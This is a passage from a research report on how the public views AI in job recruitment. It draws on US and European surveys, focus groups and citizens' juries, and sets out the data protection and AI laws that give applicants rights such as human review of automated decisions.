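| Upper income | 38% | 37% | 24% | 79% | 59% |
| Middle income | 29% | 42% | 29% | 75% | 67% |
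| Lower income | 20% | 44% | 36% | 62% | 68% |
| University degree | 35% | 39% | 26% | 81% | 61% |
| High school or less | 21% | 42% | 36% | 61% | 69% |
| White | 28% | 42% | 30% | 75% | 69% |
| Black | 26% | 40% | 34% | 59% | 62% |
| Hispanic | 28% | 40% | 31% | 65% | 61% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 36% | 37% | 26% | 66% | 54% |

Upper-income Americans were almost twice as likely as lower-income Americans to favour AI review, but they were also more likely to oppose AI making the final decision. The gap in opposition is largely due to more lower-income adults being unsure. Among adults who gave an opinion, 94% of those with upper incomes and 87% of those with lower incomes opposed AI making the final decision, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to seven. The gap in support for AI review does not shrink in the same way, as 51% of upper-income adults with an opinion favoured it, compared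 with 31% of lower-income adults.

Education may help explain why the same people favour letting AI check applications against fixed criteria but reject letting it choose whom to hire. Pew found that 56% of graduates thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same way, compared with 37% of people with a high school education or less. Graduates were also more likely to think AI would be worse than humans at seeing potential in unusual applicants (52% compared with 35%). Someone who holds both views has good reason to support AI checks but leave hiring decisions to people.

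Awareness, though a simpler explanation, can't account for much of the income gap. Graduates had heard more about AI in hiring, and about 38% of people who had heard at least a little favoured AI review, compared with 21% of those who had heard nothing. But even if awareness were 30 points higher among upper-income adults than lower-income ones, that would explain only about five points of the 18-point gap. Self-interest, which Pew did not test as an explanation, may also matter, because people with conventional careers and good qualifications have less to fear from software that compares CVs.

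Britain has a similar class divide. In a YouGov (2026) survey reported by The Global Recruiter, 30% of people in middle-class households and 20% in working-class households found it acceptable for employers to use AI to narrow down applicants. The pattern is more likely to be real because it appears in two countries where people were asked different questions. It is still unclear whether income, education or the kind of job people apply for matters most, because the three usually go together.

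### Gender, age and politics

Pew found that 70% of women and 61% of men would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring decisions. Women aged 50 and over were the most reluctant (73%) and men under 50 the least (58%).

This seems to conflict with the first experiment by Avery and colleagues, in which women were more likely to complete an application when they heard that AI would assess it. But those women were already applying for a web development job, and women in the tech workforce expected human assessors to be biased against them. Pew surveyed women in general, many of whom may never have worked in a field dominated by men.

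Older people are somewhat less willing to apply to employers that use AI in hiring. Pew found that 69% of Americans aged 50 and over would not want to apply, compared with 63% of younger adults. Older people may object to the remote format of an AI interview as much as to the AI. In a YouGov poll, 22% to 24% of Britons under 50 preferred remote interviews, compared with 11% of those aged 50 to 64 and 4% of those over 65.

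In the United States, Republicans have overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI in less than two years. Rutgers reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. A new president took office in that period, and people may have been reacting to who was promoting AI. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

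Agreement on preventing discrimination seems similarly broad. In a May 2026 survey of adults by the Leadership Conference (2026), an American civil rights coalition, 75% favoured making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The coalition says that support extended across gender, generation, race, education and party. It campaigns on this issue, and few people would tell a pollster that they didn't mind discrimination, so the breadth of support is more informative than its exact size.

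### Why many Black Americans doubt that AI would reduce bias

Black Americans are the most likely to call racial bias in hiring a major problem, but also the most likely to think that AI would make it worse. Pew asked about AI's effect only among people who considered bias a problem, which was 90% of Black adults but 76% of White adults. Converting the answers to shares of all adults gives a clearer comparison:

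| Group | See racial bias as a problem and expect AI to reduce it | See it as a problem and expect AI to make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 42% | 18% |
| White | 41% | 9% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 10% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 57% | 11% |

Black adults were about as likely as White adults to see a problem that AI could reduce, but twice as likely to see one that AI would make worse.

People who believe hiring is biased may support or oppose AI tools, depending on whether they expect software to remove recruiters' prejudice or to learn it. They may also know of other technology that works less well for them. Pew found that 25% of Black adults, compared with 16% of White adults, thought face recognition at work would definitely recognise some skin tones better than others.

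However, groups that see a lot of bias aren't always sceptical of AI. Asian adults were also much more likely than White adults to call racial bias a major problem (49% compared with 30%), yet they were the most optimistic about AI. Pew did not ask people why they expected AI to help or harm, so its survey doesn't show why the groups differed.

Much of the scepticism among Black adults reflects uncertainty. Similar shares of Black and White adults (17% and 15%) thought AI would be worse than humans at treating applicants alike, but more Black adults were unsure (30% compared with 23%) and fewer thought AI would be better.

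Despite their doubts about AI, 36% of Black adults would want to apply to an employer that uses it in hiring decisions, compared with 29% of White adults. Someone can expect software to be biased and still think a human recruiter would be no fairer, and the experiment by Kline and colleagues gives Black applicants some reason to think so. This can't fully explain who is willing to apply, because women and people on low incomes may also face prejudice from recruiters, yet they were less willing than men and people on high incomes.

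### What European workers and applicants notice

*Transparency in the datafied workplace* (Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from BIAS, the EU-funded project that also ran the workshops described by Puttick and colleagues. The survey collected 4,317 valid responses from the EU, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The main results use 4,024 people recruited through Prolific in November 2023. The researchers chose to include many young and highly educated people because they expected these groups to encounter AI more often. As a result, 86% were under 40 and 71.5% had a degree.

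The published results cover what people had noticed about AI in recruitment and at work, not whether they approved of it. Of those who had dealt with an AI system, 46% remembered being told about it, 27% said they had not been told, and 27% could not remember. The published percentages imply that about a quarter of those who had encountered AI only in recruitment remembered being told, compared with more than half of those who had encountered it only at work. Some applicants may have forgotten a notice they clicked past.

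Many people were also unsure whether they could opt out. Of those who answered a question about this, 37% said yes, 21% said sometimes, 28% said no and 15% did not remember.

About 46% of people under 40 remembered being told about AI, compared with 41% of older people. Rigotti and colleagues suggest a possible generational difference, reporting that 87% of those who remembered were under 40. But 86% of the whole sample was under 40, so the 87% figure makes the age gap look larger than it was. The gender gap was wider. About 52% of men remembered being told, compared with 40% of women and people of other genders, who were counted together. Education made no clear difference.

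The survey gave examples of AI but no definition. After reading the examples, women were more likely than men to change their answer about whether they had encountered AI, so part of the gender gap may come from differences in what men and women count as AI.

People who considered themselves part of a minority tended to report that AI systems had asked them about a larger number of personal topics. In recruitment, they reported about 10% more of the less sensitive topics, such as education or languages, a small difference that could be due to chance. Rigotti and colleagues think it is more likely that people remembered the same questions differently than that they were asked different ones. For example, someone who has lost a job opportunity because of their nationality has good reason to remember being asked about it.

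### Job seekers at risk of discrimination

FINDHR, another European project, worked with people whom online surveys can easily miss. *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026), by the European women's rights network WIDE+, covers 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia. Participants discussed both traditional and AI-assisted hiring. WIDE+'s *Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025) reports that the groups in Greece included migrants, refugees, Roma people, former prisoners, homeless people and people aged 56 to 65.

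Both the job seekers and the professionals who took part strongly preferred dealing with people face to face. Meeting a recruiter gives applicants a chance to explain things that a filter might count against them, such as years spent in prison or a qualification from another country, though it can also reveal an accent, a disability or a skin colour that a CV does not. Participants also expected transparency, accountability, feedback and human oversight, much the same safeguards that other job seekers value.

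According to AlgorithmWatch, FINDHR paid particular attention to discrimination against people with a combination of characteristics, such as being both a woman and a migrant. Checking one characteristic at a time can miss this. Suppose equal numbers of migrant women, migrant men, local women and local men apply for a job, and a tool selects 20% of the migrant women and local men but 80% of the migrant men and local women. Women, men, migrants and locals each have an overall selection rate of 50%, yet the tool rejects four out of five migrant women. Opinion polls that report race, gender and income separately can miss such groups in the same way.

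The University of Amsterdam (2026) says the project shows that many people experience discrimination in automated hiring. The discussions are good evidence of what participants experienced and feared, but weaker evidence of how often software discriminates, because applicants see only their own rejections.

### How much culture explains

Another European project, TRANSFORM, held a panel in each of eight countries, where experts, interest groups and ordinary citizens discussed AI at work. *The Future of Work in Europe* (Barthel and Wlusek, 2025) reports that all eight panels wanted transparency, fairness, human oversight and clear responsibility for outcomes. All eight also worried that AI would increase inequality, especially for groups such as migrants, older workers and people with few qualifications.

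The panels differed in emphasis. The German one worried about competitiveness, the Polish one talked about emotions, trust and dignity, and the Portuguese one concentrated on business and returns on investment. The Belgian panel discussed power and surveillance, and the Swedish one discussed designing AI together with marginalised groups. Barthel and Wlusek think these differences reflect national contexts and priorities, but one panel can't represent a country. A few more managers could make any panel sound more interested in returns on investment. The panels' agreement is not conclusive either, since the organisers gave them common themes and the discussions covered AI at work in general, not just hiring.

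Trust in institutions is one possible cultural explanation. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reports that Americans trusted their government to regulate AI less than people in any other surveyed country trusted theirs. If this distrust determined views on AI hiring, Americans should be especially opposed to it, but opposition was higher in YouGov's British poll than in Pew's American one. The polls differed in date and wording, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation. Trust in employers may matter more, because employers choose the tools and decide how to use them.

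Experience of nepotism could have the opposite effect. People who believe managers give jobs to relatives and friends may see software with no personal ties to applicants as an improvement. But people who distrust managers that much may also expect them to manipulate or ignore the software. Neither Pew nor Rigotti and colleagues report whether people had lost a job to someone with better connections, so their surveys can't show which reaction is more common.

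A third idea is that people in more individualistic societies object more to a tool that judges them by how similar people have performed. The Pew results, in which Asian Americans were the most willing to apply, are a poor test of this. Asian Americans live in the United States, the sample had only 371 of them, mostly English speakers, and they had heard more than other groups about AI in hiring. Awareness and education would probably explain only a few points of the 15-point gap between Asian and White adults, but the unexplained remainder is not evidence that group values are responsible.

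Differences between samples can also look like differences between countries. Suppose people in another country had the same views as Americans at each level of education, but researchers surveyed a sample like that of BIAS, in which 71.5% had degrees. Going by Pew's figures, about 32% of that sample would favour AI review of applications, compared with 28% of the American public. That four-point difference would come entirely from who answered, and it is twice the gap between the shares accepting AI in Pew's American survey and YouGov's British one.

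These surveys and panels covered only the United States and Europe, including Turkey. The Philippine experiment by Jabarian and Henkel adds evidence from Asia, but it recorded which interviewer call-centre applicants chose, not what the public thinks of AI hiring. The comparison includes no evidence from Africa or Latin America. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys in more than 30 countries, but general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to views on hiring, because people who use AI may still not want it to choose whom to hire.

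## What happens when people discuss the question before answering?

People who have discussed AI hiring tools for a few hours or days tend to accept software for some tasks, reject it for others and set conditions. Participants in focus groups with 33 British job seekers did this, and a citizens' jury of 29 people reached a similar position. It is much less clear whether discussion makes people more favourable to the tools. Neither study measured opinions before and after the discussions, and the organisers of both invited participants to suggest conditions.

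### Four groups of job seekers

The focus groups come from *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, a 2025 study that the ICO commissioned from Revealing Reality, an independent research agency. All participants had recently applied for a job. Each joined one of four online groups of eight to ten people, which met for about two hours. One group was for people seeking entry-level work, such as in shops and warehouses, one was for graduates, and one was for mid-level professionals. The fourth was mainly for people with negative attitudes to automated decisions, whatever their line of work.

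Half the participants came from groups that biased software might affect disproportionately, and many had been rejected several times and were still looking for work. One participant estimated that about 1% of applications made through employers' websites get a response. The sample therefore includes more critics and more frustrated applicants than a cross-section of job seekers would.

The researchers introduced the subject gradually. Participants first talked about applying for jobs, with no mention of automation, and considered the difficulties employers face. They then heard a broad definition of automated decision-making, discussed four levels of it, and finally said what they would expect of employers.

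At first, most participants thought that either a person or a machine made each decision, rather than a recruiter and software working together. They assumed that machines did almost everything in the early stages and nothing in the later ones. The broad definition provoked no strong feelings. Most guessed from very quick rejections or identical emails about different jobs that automation was already common, though none could remember an employer telling them about it.

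Poll respondents may think the same way. If so, some of the people who told Pew or YouGov that they opposed AI in hiring were rejecting hiring with no human involvement, even when they were asked about a more limited use of AI.

### Where they drew the line

| Level of automation | What the software does | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Light-touch | Filters applications on basic requirements | Most were comfortable, and many saw it as routine administration |
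| Moderate | Narrows the field, and a person makes the final choice | Many saw a possible balance, but worried about keywords and missed context |
| Comprehensive | Helps assess candidates, for example through tests or games, and makes recommendations, with human oversight | Most were negative, though some thought it fairer than keywords |
| Fully automated | Decides without a person | Everyone was negative |

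Opposition grew with each level, but at each level the software both did more of the work and judged something harder to measure, moving from whether someone had sent the right documents to whether they would suit the team. The groups therefore can't show which change people minded more. One graduate didn't mind a computer marking an online game, but said, "I see the game as the problem". Another had been told to inflate virtual balloons without bursting them, and could not see what skill this measured. Other participants worried that such tests would disadvantage older people or those with learning disabilities. But one member of the negative-attitudes group preferred tests to keyword filters because tests let applicants show what they can do.

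Participants accepted light-touch filters but rejected full automation, even though a filter that rejects applications nobody has read is fully automated. Most did not believe that full automation happened in practice. However, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many employers that automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Participants seem to have been imagining software that chooses whom to hire, rather than software that turns someone down for lacking a driving licence.

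Their position is still defensible if the filter checks only facts, because a person applying the same rule would reach the same result. One participant accepted automation for steps where "you either did it or you didn't". But many filters search for particular words. A graduate said these could exclude people who used the wrong words to describe their experience, and others described filling their CVs with keywords to get through.

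All four groups recognised that automation saves employers time and money, but they saw less benefit for applicants. Most assumed that people make better decisions than software. Their main reason was that people have common sense and can look beyond the stated criteria, for instance when a strong candidate meets five of six. Revealing Reality found that they could not otherwise explain the preference.

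Some people who had faced prejudice when applying for jobs initially expected automation to be fairer. Even a member of the group with negative attitudes toward automated hiring thought software would at least be consistent, and described an interviewer whose "face drops" at an applicant's age or sex.

Human involvement also takes time. One professional thought it would be a waste to have AI assess candidates and a person check the results, when that person could have looked at the applications in the first place. Recruiters need to reread some applications to catch the software's mistakes, but rereading all of them gives up most of the time saved.

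The mid-level professionals thought automation suited junior jobs, which attract many applicants, better than senior or specialised ones. One argued that it would not matter if software rejected a few of the better candidates, because ten people who could do the job would remain. Jurors in Coventry and Manchester had reasoned similarly, and both arguments ignore what the rejected applicants lose. The professionals were talking mostly about jobs that other people would apply for, but self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the entry-level applicants generally accepted light-touch filtering for their own jobs. Some graduates instead thought automation was more useful for technical jobs than for creative ones.

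### The conditions they set

Almost all participants wanted employers to be open about automation, and many wanted to know before they applied. They asked which criteria the software used, what data it had about them and how much a person would be involved. They also wanted feedback, whether or not an employer used automation.

Participants wanted openness for different reasons. Graduates and professionals mostly saw it as a matter of principle, while some entry-level applicants wanted to learn how to do well against the software. One said that after a few attempts "you might be able to hack the system". A minority, often people less confident with technology, feared that applicants who were good at manipulating the system would gain an advantage over them. Many participants admitted that they probably would not look for the information. A notice could still help them indirectly if journalists,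 unions or regulators read it.

Participants generally took "fair" to mean that only things affecting job performance should count, such as skills and team fit. Most did not want software to consider age, religion or other characteristics protected by discrimination law. These two wishes can conflict, because judgments of team fit are especially open to prejudice. One participant said that a panel imagining what it would be like to work with someone has "all sorts of biases". Even if a tool ignores characteristics such as sex and race, the employer still needs to collect them to check whether the tool disadvantages a group.

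Almost everyone wanted a person to make the final decision, with regular spot-checks at earlier stages. Spot-checks are a compromise between speed and human involvement. They might reveal that a filter is rejecting good applicants, but most rejected applicants would still get no individual attention.

The ICO later made these groups sound more favourable to automation than the original study supports. It said the people it "surveyed" accepted that automation can make choices fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with it filtering CVs. In the original study, only some participants thought automation could be fairer, most thought people made better decisions, and participants were comfortable mainly with automated checks on basic requirements. The ICO did report their fears of new biases and their wariness of behavioural tests.

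### A jury on automated decisions

The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019) describes a longer process. The charity brought together a jury of people from England and Wales for four days between May and October 2018, with funding from the AI company DeepMind. The jurors heard from 24 expert witnesses and considered recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. Their question was "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" The RSA defined these as computer systems that either make decisions or inform them, with or without AI.

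The witness on recruitment was an employment lawyer whose firm worked with organisations that develop or use AI tools. He said that recruiters' judgements can vary with the time of day, whereas AI does not get tired, but warned that algorithms can reinforce bias. The point about consistency persuaded some jurors, but others were reluctant to judge the tools without knowing how developers had trained them. One asked whether software at a mostly white and male company would favour white men, and another asked who decides what a "top performer" is. Several thought that only people could assess personality, and the jury was suspicious of software that analyses faces and voices in video interviews.

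Jurors were more willing to let software help decide on pay rises and promotions than on new hires. They liked having an assessment that did not depend entirely on a line manager, and one woman preferred software because she believed her employer was discriminating against her over her age. The lawyer pointed out that the same system could also help an employer decide whom to dismiss. In contrast, Newman and colleagues found that university employees thought algorithms slightly less fair than an HR team for decisions about staff. The difference may be that the jurors were comparing software with a particular boss they distrusted.

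For hiring, the jurors wanted to know the criteria, receive specific feedback, and be able to appeal. They also wanted an outside body to set guidelines and oversee employers, especially those that buy a tool they may not understand. They hoped software would send rejected applicants faster and better feedback than recruiters do. In healthcare they were less concerned about transparency, largely because they trusted the NHS. Employers that use hiring software usually don't have a comparable reputation.

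### The jury and the poll

In April 2018, a month before the jury first met, YouGov surveyed 2,074 British adults for the RSA and found that 60% opposed automated decision systems in recruitment. The RSA argued in an announcement that public engagement could significantly improve such figures.

The jury is weak evidence for that claim. YouGov asked whether people supported or opposed the systems, while the RSA asked jurors when the systems would be appropriate. A person could oppose the systems in the poll because it offered no safeguards, and then, as a juror, list the necessary safeguards without changing their mind.

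The jurors may also have started out more favourable than the public. The RSA aimed to recruit roughly equal numbers of people with positive, neutral and negative attitudes to AI, which makes for a better discussion but makes the jury harder to compare with a poll. General attitudes to AI are not the same as views on recruitment, but a group in which only about a third are negative is unlikely to match a public in which 60% object.

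The RSA let jurors try a drawing program and the voice assistant Siri, and showed them a Harry Potter chapter written with predictive text. Seeing how hard it was to perfect even one narrow task calmed some people's fears of more general AI. The demonstration would reassure people less now that one language model can write fluent prose, read CVs and conduct interviews. Jurors' conclusions depend partly on what AI can do when they meet, so a 2018 jury is an uncertain guide to what a jury would decide today.

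### Did discussion change anyone's mind?

To find out whether discussion changes opinions, researchers need to ask people the same questions before and after it. They also need a control group that answers both times without joining the discussion. Suppose opposition to AI screening falls from 60% to 45% among participants and from 60% to 55% in the control group. Something else, perhaps the news, probably accounts for five points of the participants' fall, and the discussion for the other ten. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives this reason for using a control group in its report on a forum about AI glasses and similar devices.

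The same researchers applied the method to a subject closer to hiring in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. This design is much better than a jury or focus group for measuring change. But participants discussed healthcare and housing as well as the workplace, so a change in their general view of regulation would not necessarily mean that their view of hiring had changed.

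Deliberative polls have found that discussion can make people more optimistic about AI, but those people may still not want it to reject job applicants.

In the ICO's focus groups, people's understanding changed most clearly. They first saw the question as a choice between a person and a machine, and later judged combinations of the two. Their values may not have changed. Someone who always wanted a person to make the final choice could oppose "automated hiring" at the start of the session and accept a CV filter an hour later, because the researchers had described an arrangement in which a person still made that choice.

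Who speaks probably matters too. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that a group's opinion tended to shift after participants voiced support for a position. The link was stronger when they justified the position well, but not when they made new arguments. This might help explain why the juries in Coventry and Manchester voted differently on recruitment after hearing the same evidence, although the people who speak up may just be expressing a view that others already share.

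### Sorting the reasons

A condition is useful to an employer or a government only if meeting it would change someone's answer. To test a way of finding this out, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people to each consider descriptions of five possible AI systems. Participants said whether each system should be developed and why, then completed a sentence about what would reverse their decision.

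The researchers distinguished two kinds of reason. Cost-benefit reasons concern results, such as saving time. Rule-based reasons concern whether something is right in itself, such as a belief that people should do a certain job. They also sorted the conditions for switching into three overlapping groups:

| Condition concerns | Share of answers | Equivalent in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| How well the system works, including bias and privacy | 53% | The filter recognises different words for the same skill |
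| Its effects on society, such as job losses | 42% | It does not shut the same people out of many jobs |
| How people use it | 32% | A recruiter makes the final decision |

None of the ten systems concerned recruitment, so the hiring examples are illustrations. The closest system was an AI that would interview people and decide whether they qualified for government support. Based on the published averages, about 59% of those who considered it thought it should be developed, compared with 83% for an AI that provided IT support and 38% for an AI primary school teacher. Fairness came up in 74% of the answers about the eligibility interviewer. One person would accept it if it only read and screened applications and made no decisions, a condition similar to the one the British job seekers set.

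People who gave rule-based reasons were less likely to think a system should be developed and were more confident in their answer. The rule may not have caused the opposition. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI teacher may say that children need a human because that is the easiest way to express the dislike. The percentages are also approximate, because a language model sorted the reasons and its agreement with human readers was only moderate for some categories.

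The distinction still helps with hiring. A worry that software will reject a strong candidate who meets five of six criteria is about results, and better software could fix the problem. An objection to considering someone's religion is based on a rule, and would stand even if religion helped predict performance. The demand for a human decision-maker could be about results or based on a rule. Among the American job seekers studied by Wang and colleagues, this demand did not grow as errors became more common, which is some evidence that it is not only about results.

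Hardly anyone in the study by Mun and colleagues refused to name a condition for changing their mind. The paper gives the share as 0.02%, but that would be less than one answer out of 985, so the correct figure is presumably 2%. However, participants had to complete a sentence ending in "if", so some who would never change their minds may have written something anyway.

### How hard is it to say no?

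The same problem affects citizens' juries. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe a jury they ran in Brussels on an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during shortages. Because their project was about AI, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used at all. One juror complained that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

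The jury produced a list of principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency, much like the lists experts write without consulting anyone. The eight European panels that discussed AI at work also wanted transparency, fairness and human oversight. The lists may be similar because people want the same safeguards everywhere, but organisers who ask for conditions and aim for consensus also tend to get a list that nobody could object to, whatever the technology.

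The RSA's question was more open, since "if any" allowed jurors to answer that no conditions would be enough, but the discussion still leaned towards setting conditions. When many jurors worried about machines taking people's jobs, facilitators reassured them that the systems were meant to support staff and brought them back to the question. This kept the discussion on topic, but job losses are a legitimate reason to reject a technology. The Coventry and Manchester juries had even less freedom to reject AI, because they chose between three AI systems and could not vote for a human recruiter.

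Some jurors set conditions that were close to refusals. One would let a system make final decisions if it were 100% accurate, and another doubted that anything designed by humans could be that accurate. An organiser could record such a condition as conditional acceptance when the juror was in effect saying no.

Witnesses can steer a jury without anyone intending it. In Brussels the two experts were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The organisers could have invited people from local energy-sharing groups but did not, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert. In the RSA's session on explanations, jurors worried that software would not appreciate creativity, and a speaker from the ICO assured them that AI could recognise such qualities from patterns linked to the best employees. That claim is disputable, and it came from a regulator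 whom jurors had reason to trust.

Small numbers make these problems more serious. The 33 focus group members were split among only four conversations, so one persuasive speaker could influence about a quarter of them. Dropouts shrink the groups further. In Brussels, the organisers selected 20 of about 100 volunteers, of whom 14 attended the first session and nine the last. People who give up three weekend days to talk about AI are also probably more interested in it than most.

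Companies with an interest in the outcome also sponsor or join these exercises. The RSA says that DeepMind had no part in designing or running its jury, and an independent advisory group helped choose the witnesses. Jurors checked the summaries on which the report is based, but RSA staff wrote them. More recently, Microsoft, Meta and other companies took part in a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab forum in which Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. A company can benefit without interfering in the discussion if the question is how to use AI well and nobody asks whether to use it.

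Discussion is still the best way to learn what people make of a subject they know little about. Members of the RSA jury asked the experts much harder questions on the second full day than on the first, and the ICO's groups exposed a misunderstanding that a poll would have missed. Organisers could make refusal easier by letting people vote privately, before and after the discussion, on options that include hiring without AI. They could also invite a rejected applicant to give evidence alongside the lawyers and recruiters.

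## Do employers and the law provide the safeguards people ask for?

Employers and the law provide only some of the safeguards people ask for. European data protection law lets applicants ask for a person to review an automated rejection, but many employers don't realise that this right applies to their hiring process. In the United States, the few states and cities with specific rules mostly require employers to announce that they use AI or to test it for bias. None of the main laws guarantees applicants a human assessor from the start.

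### Rights and duties

An applicant can invoke a right, for example by asking the employer to have a person look at her application again. An employer or vendor must meet a duty whether or not anyone asks, but the applicant may have no way of knowing whether they have. This table shows the situation in December 2026.

| | EU: GDPR | UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | EU: AI Act | New York City: Local Law 144 | Illinois: Human Rights Act |
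|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force since 5 February 2026 | Recruitment rules start on 2 December 2027 | In force | AI rules in force since 1 January 2026 |
| What it covers | Solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions | AI used to recruit or select people | Tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement | AI used in employment decisions |
| Disclosure | Right | Right | Duty | Duty | Duty |
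| Explanation | Right | Right | Right | Duty to list the criteria | None |
| Human decision | Right, with exceptions | None, unless the decision uses sensitive data | Duty to provide human oversight | None | None |
| Appeal | Right | Right | None | None | None |
| Opt-out | None | None | None | Applicants may ask, employers may refuse | None |
| Bias audit | None | None | Vendor's duty to check for bias | Duty | None |

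Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Employers can make such a decision only with the applicant's explicit consent, where a contract makes it necessary, or where another law authorises it. Even then, applicants can normally give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to step in. According to the ICO's *Key findings* from its 2026 review of British employers, neither consent nor contract is likely to be an appropriate basis for handling applicants' data in most recruitment.

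*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to a breach of Article 22. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its joint enforcement work in 2027.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer with a valid reason can now let software reject applicants on its own, although tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The employer must tell applicants about the decision, let them contest it and have a person review it if they ask.

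British applicants have lost a qualified right to have a person take part in the original decision, but kept the right to have a person review it afterwards. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued an appeal only a little over half as much as a human decision-maker, so they would probably consider this a poor exchange. Employers are still waiting for final guidance, which the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed as forthcoming on 13 November.

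The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk and gives vendors and employers duties such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and providing human oversight. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

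The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, even if a human made the final choice. This could help the many applicants whom the GDPR's Article 22 does not protect because a recruiter was genuinely involved. The right will have little effect on hiring until the recruitment rules start.

### The American patchwork

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI hiring tools, though ordinary discrimination law applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144 has the most detailed rules in force. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city department that enforces it, told the city council that employers may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants. But the law doesn't require the tool to pass, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using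 the tool. Anyone suing the employer for discrimination could then use that result as evidence.

Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI by employers and, since 1 January 2026, has required them to give notice when they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In Connecticut, employers have been unable since 1 October 2026 to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* explains that employers there will not have to notify applicants until 1 October 2027. Only the state's attorney general will be able to enforce the employment provisions, so an applicant who gets no notice can't sue under that law.

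Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, postponed it, and repealed it on 14 May 2026 before it took effect. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the replacement as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the 2024 law's most demanding duties for employers, but Ogletree, an employment law firm, points out that it gives job applicants notices and rights that they don't have under Colorado's general privacy law.

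A true opt-out is the hardest safeguard to find. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules that, from January 2027, let people opt out of some automated decisions. However, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

### Why approving an AI shortlist may not count

In both the EU and Britain, applicants have a right to a human review only if the original decision was solely automated, meaning that no person took a meaningful part in it. A solely automated rejection at the shortlisting stage is serious enough for this right to apply.

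The British test, set out in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, requires someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A person who simply applies the software's result does not meet this standard, even if they click the button.

The ICO gives the example of a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager has access to everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

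The law applies to each decision about each person, even when the manager has made a real choice among the candidates rated green. The people who didn't get human attention have the most reason to want it.

A recruiter meets the test by going through every candidate's score, profile and answers, considering other material such as CVs, and then deciding about each person. Employers can't meet it by pointing to the tool's designers, because the designers decide how much weight to give each quality long before anyone applies.

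Simple filters are an exception. Many employers start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in Britain, and automatically reject anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO doesn't count this as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing, so someone who ticks the wrong box, or whose foreign qualification is equivalent to the required one, can't rely on the special right to a human review. The ICO's position is consistent with its focus groups, where job seekers were comfortable with factual checks.

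An employer whose process fails the test can either have a person properly consider every candidate or accept that its decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, as in one of the ICO's examples. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours. If software rejected 9,900 people and 5% of them asked for a review, the reviews would take about 41 hours at five minutes each. The second option takes little time only if few people ask, which gives employers a reason not to advertise the right to a review.

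### What British employers were doing

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* report, published in March 2026, used evidence that more than 30 employers gave voluntarily. Most thought their tools only supported decisions. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

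Employers' mistake about who was deciding led to most of the other failures. Employers that didn't think they were making automated decisions hadn't told applicants about them or set up the safeguards the law requires. Applicants usually knew they were dealing with a tool because they used it directly, for example by playing an assessment game. But the privacy notices often gave only general information or referred them to another company's policy, so applicants could not learn how the tool reached its results or what the consequences would be.

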